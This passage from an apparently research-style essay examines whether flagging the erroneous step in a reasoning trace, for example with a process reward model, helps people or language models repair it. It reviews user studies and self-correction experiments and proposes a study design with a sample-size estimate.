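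In the software studies, localization often failed to help and sometimes misled, depending on how accurate the location was, how hard the task was and who was using the tool, so the studies don't support a general claim that it helps. The clearest gains were for professionals searching large programs with lists of suspected locations that were far better than those real tools produce.

### People checking a model's reasoning

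Research on people who check language models' reasoning is newer, and little of it involves flagged errors. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) provides a useful baseline for how well people do without flags. Its 50 participants looked for planted errors in GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic questions. The solutions averaged only 3.8 steps. Lim and colleagues compared six ways of laying out the reasoning, and the table shows four of them.

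| Format | Favourite format of | Planted errors located | False alarms on correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Plan, then steps | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template, then steps | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

Each participant checked one solution per format, so every percentage comes from a few dozen judgements at most, and the gap between the lowest and highest false-alarm rates is about three people. The mix of questions also differed between formats, because the researchers planted errors in factual questions for only two formats. The differences in how well participants located errors are large enough to take seriously, but the ranking of formats may not hold elsewhere.

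The 95.5% matters most for PRMs because when people already find nearly every error in a short, plainly written solution, a perfect flag could save them time but hardly improve their accuracy. A flag could help more with long or difficult traces. The participants' preferences also give reason for caution, since their favourite format was one of the worst for locating errors.

That warning applies to ReasonDiag, the system presented in *When the Chain Breaks* (March 2026). It uses web searches to check factual claims and a logic solver to check whether each step follows from its premises. It then marks suspect steps in red and links them to the later steps that depend on them. On 13 long traces with human labels, it flagged about 80% of the wrong sentences, but only about 31% of its flags were right. The designers accepted the false alarms because they considered a missed error worse than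 an unnecessary check.

Sixteen people used ReasonDiag on two faulty traces and rated its help in locating errors 6.25 out of 7. One participant, a mathematics student, followed the red links back from the answer of a 97-step trace and found a subtraction in which the model had failed to borrow. Another said that working out why a step was wrong still took a fair amount of reasoning. The study had no comparison group using plain text and didn't measure how often people accepted a wrong flag. Because more than two thirds of the flags were wrong, that rate would be a better measure of the system's value than the ratings are.

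Two studies measured how well people checked answers, although neither marked errors. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) reports that people verified solutions faster and more accurately with three interactive formats than with ordinary text. *HoT* (2025) highlighted the facts in a question that each part of the reasoning relied on. People then took nearly 25% less time to decide whether an answer was right, but the highlights could also lead them to trust wrong answers. A PRM display could have a similar effect if readers assume that unflagged steps are correct.

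None of these studies showed people a PRM's scores, and no other published experiment seems to have done so. It is therefore not known whether a PRM's flag helps a person repair a solution.

### Telling a model where its error is

A program can also use a named step to fix an error. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) found that the language models of the time were poor at finding mistakes even in clear-cut cases. When they gave a model the true location of a mistake and had it backtrack from there, its results improved on all five reasoning tasks. They concluded that models could correct mistakes quite well and mainly lacked the ability to find them.

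Telling a model where an error is also tells it that there is one, so a fair test needs a comparison in which the model is told only that its answer is wrong. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) measured the effect of that information alone by telling five models whether their first answer was right, without revealing the correct one. Accuracy was between 1.1 points (DeepSeek-R1) and 7.4 points (GPT-4o) higher than when the models reviewed their own answers unaided. Much of the gain came from right answers that the models would otherwise have changed, as they now kept 97% to 99.9% of their right answers. Detecting errors can therefore improve accuracy even when the models correct few of them.

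*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found larger gains when a model was told its answer was wrong and looked for the faulty step itself. Its method, Thought-ICS, has the model write its reasoning as separate thoughts, so it can go back to the one it identifies as wrong and continue differently. The table shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

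| Method | AMC competition problems | Hardest MATH problems |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 37.5% | 35% |
| Correction without separate thoughts | 45.0% | 38% |
| Majority vote over ten solutions | 60.0% | 47% |
| Thought-ICS | 77.5% | 58% |

Both correction methods knew when the answer was wrong, so the comparison between them clearly shows that dividing the reasoning into thoughts helped. The lead over majority voting is less informative because majority voting didn't have that information. A fairer comparison would be with a method that writes fresh solutions until one is right, using the same amount of computation. On multiple-choice questions, learning that an answer is wrong rules out an option, which may explain some of the very large gains. For example, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 20% to 63% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

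Naming a location can also make models correct fewer errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) gave models hints based on their own guesses about where the error was. GPT-3.5 corrected 15.5% of its errors with the hints and 26.8% without them, and a Claude model corrected 12.8% with them and 29.1% without. The paper suggests that the guesses were poor or that they tied the models to their original line of reasoning. The same Claude model detected only 10.1% of its errors when asked directly, so it corrected many that it hadn't detected, which a model can do by solving the problem again from the start.

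These results are consistent if a correct location helps and a wrong one hurts. In that case, the formula from the repair study also applies to models. Suppose a model repairs 40% of its faulty solutions when told only that they are wrong, 70% when also told which step contains the error, and 20% when pointed to the wrong step. Naming a step then helps if the location is right more than 40% of the time.

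The real rates for current models are unknown, because these experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and small open models, all far behind the best models of late 2026. A stronger model may not need a location on easy problems, because it can solve them again. A location could still help a lot on very long solutions, where starting over takes a lot of computation.

### Why repair programs can use longer lists

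An automated repair tool usually takes a ranked list of suspicious lines, edits them in turn and tests each edited program. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues describe how one such tool, SimFix, handled a bug in the Java date library Joda-Time. It tried 0, 1, 1, 81 and 0 patches at the five highest-ranked lines. None passed the tests, although 13 of the 81 contained code very similar to the correct fix.

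A repair program can test 81 patches on one line, which no programmer would do. The developers in Xia and colleagues' study lost confidence in a list after about five wrong suggestions, but wrong suggestions don't stop a program from working through the list. The program also doesn't need to understand the bug, because it can use tests to check whether a patch is acceptable. If each test run takes five seconds, 2,000 patches take less than three hours on one machine. A sensible measure of localization for a repair program is therefore the number of patches it generates before it finds one that works. According to Ang and colleagues, Qi and colleagues proposed this measure in 2013.

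A program can easily work through a long list of suspect lines, but each sound line it tries before the faulty one is another chance to accept a wrong patch that passes the tests. If every sound line has a 1% chance of producing such a patch, the risk is 4% when the fault is at rank 5 (1 − 0.99⁴) and 39% when it is at rank 50.

A program could try to repair a reasoning trace without locating the error by generating new completions from every step. For a nine-step trace, eight completions per step would take only 72 attempts. But a person or program has to recognize a good completion. During training, a reference answer can serve as an imperfect test. A new problem has no reference answer, so the PRM may have to check the completions as well as locate the error, and any mistake it consistently accepts would survive both stages. A program therefore benefits most from an accurate location when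 each attempt takes a lot of compute or when it has no reliable way to check the results.

### A user study for PRMs

An experiment could measure whether a PRM's flag helps people repair solutions. Participants would have ten minutes to correct each faulty solution to a mathematics problem. All participants would be told that every solution contains an error and that a flag may be wrong, so any benefit would come from the location alone.

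Each participant would repair 12 solutions of about ten steps. Eight would have one flagged step each, and four would have none. The accuracy of the flags would differ between groups of participants, because people adjust their trust as they learn how often a tool is right.

| Group | How the researchers choose the flagged step | Right flags out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any step, with equal chance | About 1 |
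| Half right | Expert label or a PRM's mistake | 4 |
| Mostly right | Expert label or a PRM's mistake | 6 |
| Always right | Expert label | 8 |

The wrong flags in the middle two groups should be steps that a real PRM wrongly picked. Such steps are likely to look more suspicious than random ones, and many will be consequences of the true error. The random group tests whether any flag helps, perhaps by making people read more carefully. In *How Helpful Are Automated Debugging Tools?*, Rößler proposed a similar control for software. Students in a programming course would choose among several neutrally named kinds of debugging feedback, one of which would be random.

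The solutions should contain natural errors and be hard enough that people repair roughly 30% to 60% of them without a flag. The study would need a pilot to find such solutions, because problems as easy as those of Lim and colleagues would leave no room for improvement. Some people should see each solution with a flag and others should see it without one, so that its difficulty doesn't favour either condition.

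The main outcome would be a valid corrected solution, as judged by graders who don't know which flag the participant saw. A correct final answer alone wouldn't be enough. Graders should accept any valid repair, in line with Rößler's argument that a bug often has no single right location. The researchers should also record how often people changed a sound step because of a wrong flag, and whether they repaired the solution or started again. The time analysis should include failed attempts, counted as having reached the time limit.

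About 160 people, in four groups of 40, would be enough to detect a fairly large effect. Suppose participants with random flags repair 40% of the solutions. An 80% chance of detecting a rise to 55% in another group then requires about 173 independent attempts per group. But each person would attempt eight flagged solutions, and attempts by the same person tend to be similar. With a correlation of 0.1 between them, the number of attempts needed rises by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7, to about 294. That is 37 people per group, or 40 to allow for dropouts.

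Comparing right and wrong flags within each group would give the success rates for the break-even formula. Researchers could then use a PRM's localization accuracy to estimate whether its flags would help people like the participants. If success with right flags were much higher in the "always right" group than in the "half right" group, the estimate would also have to account for how much people trust the flags.

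PRMs also raise false alarms, so participants should next see a separate set of correct solutions, some with a false flag. With different instructions for this set, they would first decide whether each solution contains an error. This would measure how often a false flag persuades someone to "correct" reasoning that was right.

The same materials would work with language models as the users, at much lower cost. A model would try to repair each faulty solution when told only that it is wrong, and again when given a random step, the PRM's step or the expert's step as the location of the error. Every condition should allow the same amount of computation, including one in which the model solves the problem from scratch. If the fresh attempts did as well as the repairs, the location would have added nothing for that model.
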